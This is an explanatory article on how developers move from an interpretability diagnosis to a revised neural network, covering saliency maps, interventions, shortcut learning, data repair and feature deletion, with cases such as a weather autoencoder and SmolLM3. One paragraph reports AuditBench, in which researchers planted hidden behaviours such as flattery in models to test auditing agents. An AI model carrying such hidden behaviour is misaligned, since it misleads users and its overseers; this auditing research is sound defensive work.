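# From diagnosis to revised model: changing features or architecture, and the cost of testing each change

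## The steps from a diagnosed failure to a revised model

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a row of figures, into an output, such as a label or a forecast, through a long chain of simple calculations. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets most of the numbers in those calculations by working through example data. When the trained network makes mistakes, its developers can often get some account of how it reached a wrong output, using methods from a research field called interpretability. Repairing the network is a separate job, in which developers decide what to change, make the change, and usually train the network again to learn whether it helped.

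### What developers set and what training sets

A *feature* is a piece of information that the network receives as input, together with its encoding. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that Swedish banks used to value property. Its features came from past sales, facts about individual properties, demographics and geography. The encoding can matter a good deal, for example whether such a network receives a location as a postcode or as a pair of coordinates.

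The *architecture* of a network is its layers, the connections between them and the operations they perform. The *weights* are the numbers in those operations that set how strongly one value influences the next. A large network has billions of them.

Training finds the network's weights. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes it as a cycle of two passes. In the forward pass, the network makes predictions for a batch of examples, and the system calculates the *loss*, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. In the backward pass, the system works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In the simplest version, a weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, controls the size of the step. The cycle repeats many thousands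 of times.

Training changes only the weights. People set the features, the architecture, the example data and the definition of the loss, so more training cannot supply a missing input or restore detail that a layer discards. Developers usually cannot repair a network by editing its weights by hand either. Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, write that fixing ordinary software mostly means changing some statements in the program, whereas directly changing a few weights affects a model's behaviour in ways nobody can interpret. The developer therefore changes something that people set, then uses training to find new weights, because the old ones fitted the old design. A new feature, for example, brings connections that have no learned weights yet.

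Explanations of a network's output come in a few common forms, all of which describe the network as it stands. A saliency map colours an image according to how much each area influenced the output. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. Some networks use attention, an operation that mixes information from different positions of the input in varying proportions, and an attention map shows those proportions.

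### The loop, and where it gets stuck

*Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that sorts photographs of people by gender and relies on a snowboard as a sign of a man. A repair would go roughly as follows. Someone notices that the network labels women on snowboards as men. The developer obtains an explanation, in this case a saliency map with its hottest area on the board, and uses it to form a hypothesis, a claim about the cause that predicts what will happen if something specific changes. The hypothesis might be that the training photographs show snowboards mostly with men, and that the errors will fall once the data contain as many women on boards. (Researchers call the snowboard a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model.)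 The developer then revises the training data by adding new photographs, retrains the network, and evaluates it both on women with snowboards and on the pictures it got right before. If the errors remain, the hypothesis was wrong or incomplete and the developer needs another.

A *verification cycle* is one round of revising the model, training it and evaluating the result. Producing another saliency map takes little time and compute by comparison, so the time and compute needed for a repair depend mainly on how many cycles the developer runs before the results support a hypothesis.

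That number can be large because the explanation doesn't determine which revision to make. Given the same snowboard map, a developer could crop every photograph to the person, which changes the features, or add a term to the loss that penalises reliance on the background, which changes the training objective. Sometimes the explanation also doesn't show what needs fixing. In an oil-exploration project that Arpteg and colleagues followed, sensitivity analysis estimated how much each geological parameter affected the predictions, but it could not account for places where the data were poor. The engineers were very reluctant to drill a hole costing more than a million dollars on that basis.

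Practitioners interviewed for *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) asked for software that proposes specific fixes. One wanted a tool that would respond to a rising test loss (the loss on examples kept out of training) with advice to lower the learning rate, add layers or add data. The developer would still have to choose among these revisions, and adding layers could well make things worse if the cause is that the network has memorised its training examples.

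Choosing the right change requires knowing what each layer does to the information passing through it and knowing the domain the data come from. *iNNspector* (2024), a paper on a visual debugging tool, collects faults that had taken up developers' time, including timestamps that nobody had converted to Coordinated Universal Time. A network will still fit such data without an error message, but its results will be somewhat worse. A developer who knows only networks would probably respond by adjusting layers, but knowing how the timestamps were produced might lead them to suspect the data.

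Some methods build domain knowledge into the model from the start. In a concept bottleneck model, experts name the concepts that matter, and the network learns to predict those concepts first and base its final output on them. An expert can then correct a wrong concept without retraining the network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a clear improvement in modelling knee osteoarthritis from X-rays after experts made such corrections. It also notes that the experts' concepts do not transfer easily to other tasks, or in some cases even to other datasets, so experts have to supply new knowledge each time.

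Even an expert's choice remains a guess until the network has trained. Arpteg and colleagues noted in 2018 that large networks sometimes took days or weeks to train, with perhaps only an overall error estimate to go by in the meantime and no guarantee that the result would ever be good enough. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that retraining a flawed model can also introduce other unexpected outcomes. The evaluation therefore has to include cases that worked before.

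### Five engineers and their saliency maps

Sun and colleagues began their 2023 study by interviewing five practitioners about how they used explanations at work. All five built convolutional networks, a common type of image network, and already used saliency maps. The interviews lasted 37 to 67 minutes, with an average of 54. All five had strong reasons for using the maps, mostly to check whether a network would work on images unlike those it was trained on. One engineer, whose classifiers had more than 4,000 classes, used them to compare finished networks, which is easier than revising a network because the alternatives already exist.

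Under the heading "Hard to Steer as Intended", Sun and colleagues write that all five participants agreed it was challenging, or often not feasible, to change a model's future behaviour based on such insights. However, the paper's table of who supported each finding marks only two of them, and a later passage on the design of the researchers' software also cites two participants for this point. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the other three agreed when the subject came up but had little to add. It seems safer to treat the finding as two first-hand accounts from a small group, which the researchers found through a company bulletin and industry acquaintances.

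The more telling of them came from a data science advisor who worked on detecting objects in images and video. When his team examined the model's mistakes, the saliency maps were totally unreasonable, and he said they gave the team no real insight. He thought an "architectural leap or something I don't know" was missing, and the team never solved many of the failures.

A saliency map that highlights areas that make no sense is some evidence that the network did not base its output on the right part of the image, but no evidence of why. The image may have been too coarse to contain the relevant detail, the architecture may have lost that detail, or the training data may have rewarded something else. The map itself may also have been misleading, because saliency methods are approximations. Each possibility calls for different work, and most call for a new training run. The advisor wished for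 a drawing tool with which he could mark the neglected parts of an image and retrain the network on the marks, and Sun and colleagues later built something close to it.

The other account is from an engineer who worked on detecting fake receipts. He tried adding training examples to counterbalance the class that failed, but the results were not promising and he was still looking for another method. A third participant had doubts about the earlier step, diagnosis. He compared arguing from selected saliency maps to cherry-picking, since nobody could tell whether a few bad examples showed a real pattern or noise that would not recur.

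### The weather autoencoder

An older case gives an idea of how much effort the search can take. Arpteg and colleagues describe a project with a national meteorological agency to forecast weather with a neural network, ultimately to predict the output of wind turbines. The data covered twelve years and came to more than a terabyte of satellite images, weather observations and maps. Three data scientists, two developers and several meteorologists worked on it, so the team had domain knowledge.

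One of the main components was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a smaller code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In early tests, the rebuilt weather data had very poor resolution for no obvious reason. The team ran several hundred experiments with different networks over two weeks before finding that the cause was an overly aggressive pooling operation.

Pooling shrinks a grid of values by replacing each small block with a single number, often the block's largest value or its average. Designers use it to reduce computation and to make a network less sensitive to exact positions. With two-by-two blocks, a 256 by 256 grid becomes 128 by 128, and after three such steps it is 32 by 32, with one number for every 64 in the original. Pooling also loses detail. For example, a block with the values 0, 0, 10 and 10 contains a sharp edge and a block of four 5s is flat,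 but both average 5, so later layers that receive only the average can't tell them apart. In the weather network, pooling came before the main encoding, so the rest of the autoencoder worked on data that had already lost its detail.

Blurred output could have several causes other than pooling. An autoencoder's copy is never perfect, because the code is smaller than the input. Blur could also mean that the code was too small, that the half of the network that rebuilds the input was too weak, or that training had stopped too soon. The loss can cause it as well. If the network minimises squared error and the code leaves the position of a weather front uncertain, the best prediction is a smeared average of the possible positions. A developer who suspected the code would enlarge it, retrain, and see little improvement, because pooling had removed the detail before it reached the code.

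Similar symptoms can have different causes. One of the developers in *iNNspector* had an autoencoder with much the same symptoms as the weather team's, stagnant training and poor reconstructions. After hours of manual debugging, he traced the problem to an activation function, the simple non-linear operation that follows a layer. His type of autoencoder needs the values in its code to follow a bell curve, and the function he had chosen distorted that shape, so changing the pooling would not have helped.

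Arpteg and colleagues blame the two weeks on the lack of easy debugging tools, which is plausible, though they do not say how the team identified the pooling layer as the cause. Passing one sharp image through the trained network and inspecting the values just after pooling would probably have exposed the loss of detail without any retraining. Several hundred experiments in fourteen days means some twenty a day or more, so the runs must have been short, or many of them ran in parallel. A team could not search this way with networks that take a week to train.

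Teams training language models in 2025 and 2026 still go through the same loop as in these two older accounts. Examples include Marin, an open-model project that changed its architecture mid-run after other fixes had failed, and Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, from May 2026, describes improvements to models as coming largely from trial and error.

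Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes one such round. The company was training SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, on 384 processors. After about a trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the model scored worse than its smaller, 1.7-billion-weight predecessor had at the same point. The loss was still falling and nothing in the logs looked wrong. The engineers had already tested every change of architecture and data that separated the two models, so few possible causes remained. The most obvious was tensor parallelism, a technique that splits the weights of each layer across several processors. They trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with and without it, and the version with it was consistently worse. The code had given every processor the same random seed, so the parts of a layer started out with correlated weights. The engineers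 corrected the seeds, checked that the difference had disappeared, and restarted the main run. One pair of training runs was enough to confirm the suspicion, probably because the earlier tests had ruled out almost everything else.

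## Turning an explanation into a testable hypothesis

A developer who starts from an explanation alone usually has many more possible causes to test than Hugging Face's engineers did, and retraining the model to test each one would be slow. The developer can test many of them without retraining, by changing an input or a value inside the network and measuring how the output changes. This is an *intervention on the trained model*, and it can take minutes when retraining might take days.

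### Stating a claim that could fail

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an error becomes a hypothesis that a test could refute. A prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, an open language model from Google, to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses the model got the range wrong, for instance giving it as 2 to 9.

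Saying that the model misread the function fits this error but gives no prediction to test. A testable hypothesis is that the parameter names, max and min, caused the error, in which case neutral names should remove it. With the parameters renamed a and b and the arithmetic unchanged, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The names upper and lower also caused the error, while multiplier and offset did not, so the cause was names that suggest a range rather than the specific words max and min.

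Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt because a language model's answers vary between runs. In their evaluation data, an edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. A developer who doesn't set such thresholds before the test can read almost any result as support for their explanation. An investigation with 5 to 15 edits cost Karvonen and colleagues roughly one to two dollars in model charges.

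Before testing anything, the developer should also write down the other causes that would produce the same explanation, then choose an intervention whose result would differ depending on which cause is the real one.

### A watermark, and a patch somewhere else

In an invented example, a network sorts photographs of roofs into damaged and sound. One insurer that supplied photographs prints a watermark in the lower right corner, and the network correctly classifies 92% of test photographs with the watermark. Its saliency maps are often hottest in that corner. The developer hypothesizes that the network treats the watermark as a sign of damage, because that insurer mostly sent photographs of damaged roofs. The network might instead be responding to debris on the ground, which tends to lie in the lower part of a picture. Or the saliency maps might be misleading, and the corner might have little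 effect on the classification.

The developer covers the watermark with a grey patch, and accuracy falls from 92% to 71%. But any grey patch might lower accuracy, because the network wasn't trained on photographs that had them. So as a control, the developer covers an area of equal size elsewhere in the same photographs, and accuracy falls only to 90%.

The control rules out the idea that covering any area of that size does the harm, so the map was right that something in that corner matters to the network. However, the patch also hid whatever was behind the watermark, so debris remains a possible cause. Covering the same corner in photographs without a watermark would test that. The control may also have been too weak, because a second patch that fell on plain sky would have removed nothing the network could have used. The developer should try several positions, including ones with more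 detail. A more direct test is to paste the watermark onto photographs of undamaged roofs that the network classifies correctly, and count how many it now classifies as damaged.

Even if all these tests support the hypothesis, the developer has learned only that the network relies on the watermark, not that the watermark is a shortcut. Covering the holes in the roofs would also lower accuracy, but relying on the holes isn't a shortcut because they are damage. Someone who knows where the photographs came from has to judge whether the watermark will still appear with damage in the photographs people give the network.

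The 71% also comes from a network that learned to rely on the watermark and was then tested without it, so it doesn't predict how a retrained network would score. A network trained without the watermark may make better use of the roof, or it may pick up another trace of the same insurer, such as the colour balance of the insurer's cameras.

Looking for correlations in the training data is a poor substitute for such tests. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They had a language model propose surface patterns that might go with a label, and kept those whose association held up in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrote sentences to remove the pattern while preserving the correct answer. For each pair, they calculated

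Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text),

where p is the probability the network gives to the label associated with the pattern. They counted a pattern as used if removing it lowered this probability by more than about 3 percentage points on average and the change was statistically significant.

BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, and its relative RoBERTa relied on six, although both had trained on the same data. In one pattern, the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". The odds of the associated label were ten times as high when this pattern was present, but the test did not show that either model used it. Rebalancing the data to break that correlation would probably have wasted a training run.

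Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 edits and found that 94 preserved the correct answer. They acknowledge that an edit cannot hold every other property of a sentence fixed. When several patterns occurred together, they removed them all at once, so Δp is an upper limit on what any one of those patterns contributes. A control edit that changes as many words but leaves the pattern in place would help, for the same reason as the second grey patch.

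They also found no shortcut to repair in sentiment classification. None of the 13 word patterns they could test (5 in one dataset, 8 in another) qualified as a shortcut, and attempts to remove the network's reliance on them in film reviews left accuracy at about 92%. The steady accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing a real shortcut often leaves accuracy on ordinary test data unchanged too. On the sentence-pair task, their best repair of BERT lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set by at most 1.2 points but raised it by 12.6 points on HANS, a test set on which shortcuts such as word overlap give wrong answers.

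### Changing values inside the network

The developer can run the same kind of experiment on *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next while the network processes an input. Replacing some activations with their average over many inputs removes what was specific to the current input but leaves a typical value. Setting them to zero is simpler, but if later layers rarely receive zeros, the output may change for that reason alone.

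The other option is to copy activations from a different example. Suppose the network classifies roof A as damaged and roof B as sound. The developer runs the network on B, saves the activations from one part of a layer, then runs it on A with the saved values replacing A's own. If the answer changes to "sound", that part carries information that distinguishes the two roofs. As a control, the developer repeats the test with activations from the same part of the layer for a third roof, which the network also classifies as damaged. This should not change the answer.

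Activations can also help a developer decide whether to revise the features or the architecture. For the blurred weather maps of the previous section, the developer could prepare two grids that differ only in the position of a sharp front and compare their activations at each layer. If the encoded inputs are identical, the features don't capture the front's position, and no new architecture will restore it. If the activations differ before pooling and match after it, pooling has discarded the position.

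An intervention on one part of a model often accounts for only some of a failure. The short survey *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (Vares and Johnson, 2025) points out that wrong predictions come from a combination of the network's structure, the input data and interactions among neurons, not from a single faulty component. It also lists repair methods that fixed the targeted behaviour but reduced accuracy elsewhere.

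### What each kind of explanation justifies

A saliency map can justify the choice of where to intervene, but it does not show which property of that place matters, such as its colour, texture or shape. Low saliency in an area also does not prove that the network does not use it, because some cues, such as overall blur, have no clear location for a map to highlight.

For tabular data, a feature attribution justifies a similar first guess, but it is hard to interpret when two inputs carry much the same information. If a property-valuation network receives both a postcode and coordinates, the attribution method may split the credit between them or give nearly all of it to one. A low score is therefore not a reason to drop an input. Altering the postcode and coordinates together would show how much the network depends on location.

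A newer kind of explanation uses learned internal features, which are patterns in a network's activations, unlike the input features in the rest of this text. Researchers usually find them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one input. Ideally each number stands for a recognisable concept, which a person or a language model names after looking at the inputs that make the number large. An active feature is evidence that information about the concept is present in the network, but the network may not use it for the output in question.

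Karvonen and colleagues measured this gap for a related tool, the natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. For edits known to change a behaviour, the descriptions almost always mentioned both the behaviour and what the edit altered, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

Setting an internal feature to zero can test whether a model uses it. *Aligned Training* (2026), a paper on improving sparse autoencoders, describes a benchmark that does this. A classifier learns to predict people's professions from internal features, using data in which profession and gender are correlated. The experimenters then set the features that encode gender to zero and measure the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. High accuracy means the features separate gender from profession well enough to remove one without damaging the other. The network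 that produced the activations needs no retraining. But the benchmark starts from a known shortcut, so it does not measure whether anyone would have suspected gender without knowing about it beforehand.

Testing many features also produces false positives. A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features. If a developer uses the usual 5% significance threshold to test 10,000 features that have no effect, about 500 will appear to matter by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that measuring the effect of each feature does not solve this problem. The developer should use a stricter threshold and repeat the promising tests on fresh examples.

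### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

The roof developer suspected a watermark. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would help someone who had no such suspicion. They planted one of three signals in the training images for a single class: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern, or a blurred background. The tasks included estimating age from hand X-rays and recognising dog breeds.

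To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they used an intervention. They took images without the signal that the network did not assign to the target class, added the signal, and calculated

spurious score = P(network now predicts the target class).

A network counted as faulty if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

Saliency maps highlighted a visible tag when the network relied on it, but they did poorly with blur and also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues took maps from sound networks, which ignored the tag, and compared them with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The similarity scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, on a scale where two random images score close to zero and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. A highlighted watermark is therefore fairly weak evidence that a network relies on it until someone covers the watermark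 and checks whether the prediction changes.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, participants did not conclusively reject the faulty networks, giving them a median rating of 3 with each of the three explanation methods and 4 with no explanation. With a warning, only participants using TCAV rejected them, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user names, so it suits people who already have a suspicion. The explanations did help unwarned participants a little, since the median with two of the three methods was 4 for sound networks and 3 for faulty ones, but a rating of 3 is unlikely to stop anyone from releasing a model.

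*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) immediately disputed the general conclusion, proposing a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown shortcuts and arguing that some may be effective. The 2022 experiments also used image networks and methods that are now old.

Recent tests have had mixed results. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a largely automatic method that searches explanations for recurring sounds. The experimenters planted five misleading correlations, and the classifiers learned four as shortcuts. The search clearly identified three of those four. For the fourth, it reported a continuous sound when the true cause was wind, which would at least help a developer decide where to listen. It raised no false alarms. This result is better than the 2022 one, but it covers only five cases, all with distinct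 sounds that the experimenters chose.

Tests on language models have been less favourable to learned internal features. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery, in 56 models and had an AI agent try to identify the behaviours. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access. Sparse autoencoders added little, but a tool that tried many different prompts and collected the continuations raised the rate to 58.0%.

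Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted in the model. They gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about activations. For both main target models, and with agents from three companies, none of the three tools improved predictions over reading the transcript alone. The agents could read activations but not change them, because changing them might have revealed the answer. The result therefore does not apply to interventions inside the network, but it suggests that developers may find the cause of a natural failure sooner by editing inputs than by reading lists of internal features.

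### Choosing what to revise

Even after an intervention confirms that a model relies on a feature, the right revision depends on why that reliance is harmful. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) distinguish a spurious cue, which has no causal connection with the class, from a genuine cue that the network overemphasises. They used learned features from a separate network to describe where an image classifier went wrong. The classifier misclassified 31% of purses overall, but 42% of those on which a feature resembling a buckle was weak. That group contained 64% of all the errors on purses.

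A buckle is part of a purse, so removing it from every image would throw away useful information. Singla and colleagues suggest hiding it in the training set, which would make the network use the rest of the purse as well. For monasteries that the network recognised by their surroundings, they suggest adding images with more varied backgrounds. They leave human experts to decide whether a cue is spurious or overemphasised. Their purse figures also show only a correlation, because purses without buckles may be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as a softer shape. Hiding the buckles on purses that the network classifies correctly would test whether the missing buckle causes the errors before anyone retrains the network.

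The table pairs some common findings with a possible revision and a test that requires few resources. These tests can refute the hypothesis behind a revision, but showing that the revision works requires training the revised model.

| Finding | Candidate revision | Cheapest test that would refute the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The saliency map is hottest on a watermark | Crop or cover the watermark in every image | Cover the watermark, then an equal area elsewhere. The hypothesis fails if accuracy falls by about the same amount. |
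| Errors cluster where a genuine cue is missing, such as a buckle | Hide the cue in some training images | Hide the cue in images the network gets right. It fails if the network still gets them right. |
| A word goes with one label in the training data | Rebalance the data | Rewrite sentences without the word, keeping the meaning. It fails if the predictions barely move. |
| The output lacks fine detail | Reduce the pooling | Compare activations before and after pooling for two inputs that differ only in the detail. It fails if they still differ clearly afterwards. |
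| An input that experts consider vital has an attribution near zero | Encode the input differently | Vary it over a realistic range, along with any input that duplicates it. It fails if the output responds as the experts expect. |
| An internal feature linked to a shortcut is active during errors | Add data that breaks the link | Replace the feature with its average, then do the same to unrelated features. It fails if the errors remain, or if every replacement has the same effect. |
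| A language model fails questions that combine several facts | Add training examples about the facts | Ask about each fact separately. It fails if the model already answers them all correctly. |

An attention map needs particular care, because two different mechanisms can produce the same pattern, as the later case of attention sinks illustrates.

### Supervising where the network looks

Some of these problems don't require new features or a new architecture. One alternative is to change the training objective so that the network's saliency maps agree with a person's judgement. Researchers in this area call the region highlighted by a saliency map the network's "attention", a term unrelated to the attention operation in language models.

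Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, built a method of this kind called GRADIA. People first sort images by whether the prediction was accurate and whether the map was reasonable. This picks out the lucky guesses, such as a photograph of a man that the network labels correctly while its map highlights a bicycle. They then redraw the faulty maps, and the network trains further on a joint loss. In outline,

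L = L_prediction + λ · L_attention,

where L_attention measures how far the network's map is from the human one and λ sets how much that counts. In tests on 5,000 photographs of men and women, the maps improved. Accuracy gained too when training examples were scarce, which makes sense, since a drawn outline gives the network information that a larger dataset might have supplied anyway.

After interviewing practitioners, Sun and colleagues built DeepFuse, an interactive tool for the same kind of correction, and evaluated it with 12 developers over two consecutive days. The task was again to classify people by gender, using 2,000 photographs and ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. The researchers added a green star to a third of the photographs of men in the training set. In the validation and test sets, they added the star only to photographs of women. The network learned to associate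 the star with men, so its accuracy was 74% on photographs without stars but 43.8% on the validation set.

On the first day, participants spent about 25 minutes on average reviewing the saliency maps and correcting the unreasonable ones. Further training took at least a few hours, and participants examined the result the next day.

| Network | Test accuracy | Overlap of map with person (0 to 1) | Reasonable maps |
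|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 0.12 | 51.8% |
| Further training without corrected maps | 79.0% | 0.26 | 79.4% |
| Further training with corrected maps (average of 12) | 82.95% | 0.39 | 89.55% |

All 12 corrected networks beat the ordinary one on all three measures. But ordinary further training accounted for about 31 points of the 35-point gain in accuracy, and the corrected maps accounted for the other 4. The 79.0% also comes from a single network, so the size of the difference depends partly on chance in that one run.

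A more serious weakness is that every woman in the test set had a star and no man did, so a network that had learned the opposite shortcut, that a star means a woman, would have scored perfectly. The participants corrected maps on validation photographs with the same pattern, and if the further training used those photographs, it could have taught the network this shortcut. The greater overlap with the person is evidence against a complete reversal, but it comes from saliency maps. Adding stars to randomly chosen men and women and checking whether the predictions changed would have shown whether the network relied on the stars, without any retraining.

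Six participants said that judging which parts of an image the network should use was subjective, and five were concerned about larger datasets. Sun and colleagues think people should not have to review more than a few thousand images or spend more than an hour doing so. The method also suits objects with a clear outline better than faults such as background blur.

### Repairing the training data

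The other main option is to keep the network's design and change its training examples. For the roof network, that would mean collecting watermarked photographs of sound roofs. It is harder to know what to add for a language model with gaps in its knowledge.

In *Programming with Data*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model's failures traceable to missing training data. They took textbook-grade documents in 16 disciplines and extracted concepts, relations between pairs of concepts, and chains of reasoning that combine them. They wrote training examples from the concepts and relations, and test questions from the chains. When a model failed a question, they could follow the question's chain back to the concepts it required.

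A language model then classified each failure as a concept gap or a reasoning deficit. A concept gap meant that the tested model lacked or confused a piece of knowledge, and the repair was a set of examples contrasting that concept with related ones. A reasoning deficit meant that the tested model had the knowledge it needed but combined it wrongly, and the repair was a set of worked examples with the intermediate steps. For instance, one tested model could list the signs of high blood potassium on an ECG but left out the inactivation of sodium channels, which explains why cells stop responding. The language model diagnosed a concept gap, and after training on examples about sodium channels, the tested model gave the full mechanism.

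All nine models improved on average after one round of repair, by between 0.77 and 32.67 points, with a median of 3.72. The model that gained the most had started at 30% because it could not follow the test's format, so much of its improvement probably had little to do with subject knowledge. But astronomy scores fell in five of the nine models, by as much as 7 points, and the model with the smallest average gain declined in 6 of its 16 disciplines.

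Pan and colleagues also compared their method with other ways of generating training data, using the same number of examples. With 5,000 per discipline, the repaired model scored 72.1%, almost 16 points above the best alternative at that size. However, the alternatives did better with less data, and the best of them reached 68.1% with 2,000 examples, about 4 points below the repaired model's 72.1%.

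These gains call for caution mainly because the researchers built the repairs from errors on the same benchmark they used to score them. The reasoning chains appeared only in the test during the first round of training, but in the repair round, the worked examples for a reasoning deficit went step by step through the chain that the model had failed. Some of the gain may therefore come from practising for the test. On two outside benchmarks, most of the models ended close to where they had started, with a median rise of 0.27 points on one. The exception was a model that lost 11 points on the other benchmark in the first round and recovered less than one point in the repair round. The repairs themselves did no visible general harm. Testing the models on chains held back from diagnosis would better measure what they had learned.

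Data repair also works only if the inputs can carry the missing information. If the roof photographs are too coarse to show a cracked tile, more photographs at the same resolution will not help the network find one.

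## Changing the input features

When the inputs lack something the task needs, or contain something the model should not use, the developer has to add a feature, remove one, encode one differently, or constrain how the model uses one. Much of the evidence comes from tables of medical data, where each feature has a name and a doctor can say what effect it should have.

| Change | Finding that supports it | Knowledge it needs | How it goes wrong |
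|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Masking the feature changes the output, and its link with the answer will not hold in use | Where the data came from, and what people will know at the moment of prediction | Other features stand in for the deleted one |
| Add | Experts can tell apart cases that have identical inputs | What the experts look at, and whether anyone records it in time | The new feature gives away the answer, or contains errors of its own |
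| Encode differently | The information is present, but the output responds to it weakly or erratically | What each value means, including blanks and zeros | The new encoding discards detail |
| Constrain | The output moves the wrong way when the feature changes | Which direction is right, and over what range | The same effect returns through an unconstrained feature |

### Why deletion may leave the fault in place

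The clearest reason to delete a feature is leakage, which means the feature contains information about the answer that won't be available when the model is in use. A practitioner's blog post, Mindful Modeler's *Use interpretability to improve and debug your ML model*, recommends looking for features with suspiciously high importance. Leakage can matter more than the choice of model. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports that five kinds of model, including boosted trees and a neural network, scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440 when screening for heart disease from the same survey answers.

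Deleting a shortcut is less reliable, because the remaining features often carry much of the same information. Take a shortcut s and a remaining feature r, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The best linear estimate of s from r is 0.9r, which recovers 0.9² = 0.81 of the variance of s. If the original linear model was

y = a·s + b·r,

then retraining without s gives r a weight of b + 0.9a. Most of the shortcut's influence has moved to r.

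Several weak substitutes combined can recover more of s than one strong one. Two features that each have a correlation of 0.7 with s, and none with each other, together recover 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 of its variance. A neural network can also use non-linear relationships, so these figures are minimums.

*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) demonstrates the problem with simulated salaries. Men work 40 hours a week on average and women 30. Everyone earns one unit per weekly hour, and men get another 20 units for being men. The average pay gap is therefore 30 units, 10 of which come from the difference in hours. Deleting sex and retraining the model did not change its predictions, because hours still indicated sex.

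They then split the original model into separate parts for sex, hours and the combination of the two, and dropped every part that involved sex. This removed the direct effect of sex and kept the effect of hours. On a real dataset with the same two features, the two methods differed in the same way, but less. Someone still has to decide whether a difference in hours is a fair reason for a difference in pay, since this cannot be determined from the data.

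Before retraining, a developer can look for substitutes by training a small model to predict the deleted feature from the others. If it succeeds on held-out data, the main model can probably recover the feature too. After retraining, the most informative cases are those where the deleted feature and its substitute disagree. In the simulation, a woman who works 40 hours earns 40 units, but the retrained model would predict about 60. The error is now in how steeply predicted pay rises with hours. Comparing men and women who work the same hours would miss it, because a model that receives only hours gives them the same prediction.

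Removing features can also take more rounds than the developer expected. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) describes removing features associated with race from a model that directs police patrols. Each retraining changed the relative importance of the remaining features, and the developers worried early on that the cycle would never end. After removing six features, they retrained on the remaining 14, then retrained again on 13. In a worked example from *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020), deleting one shortcut raised the weight on another from 2/3 to 1.

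### Removing words from a text classifier

Repeatedly deleting features can work if someone recognises the substitutes as they appear. The best-known demonstration is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME. To explain one output, LIME varies the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. For text, the explanation is a list of weighted words.

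The classifier in the experiment sorted posts from two internet newsgroups, one on atheism and one on Christianity. It classified 94.0% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. Removing the headers was not enough, because the classifier then used the names of frequent posters.

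To estimate how the classifier would do on other text, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each topic. The classifier got 57.3% of them right, compared with 50% for guessing. After the researchers removed many of the unhelpful features by hand, accuracy rose to 69.0% on the web pages but fell to 88.6% on the newsgroup posts, so a developer who looked only at the newsgroup score would have rejected the change.

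The researchers then had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, do the cleaning. Ten workers each saw explanations of ten posts, with ten words in each explanation, and marked the words to delete. The researchers trained a new classifier for each worker and showed each classifier to five more workers. They then repeated the process, so the three rounds produced 10, 50 and 250 classifiers. The workers had no background in machine learning and did not know that the web pages existed.

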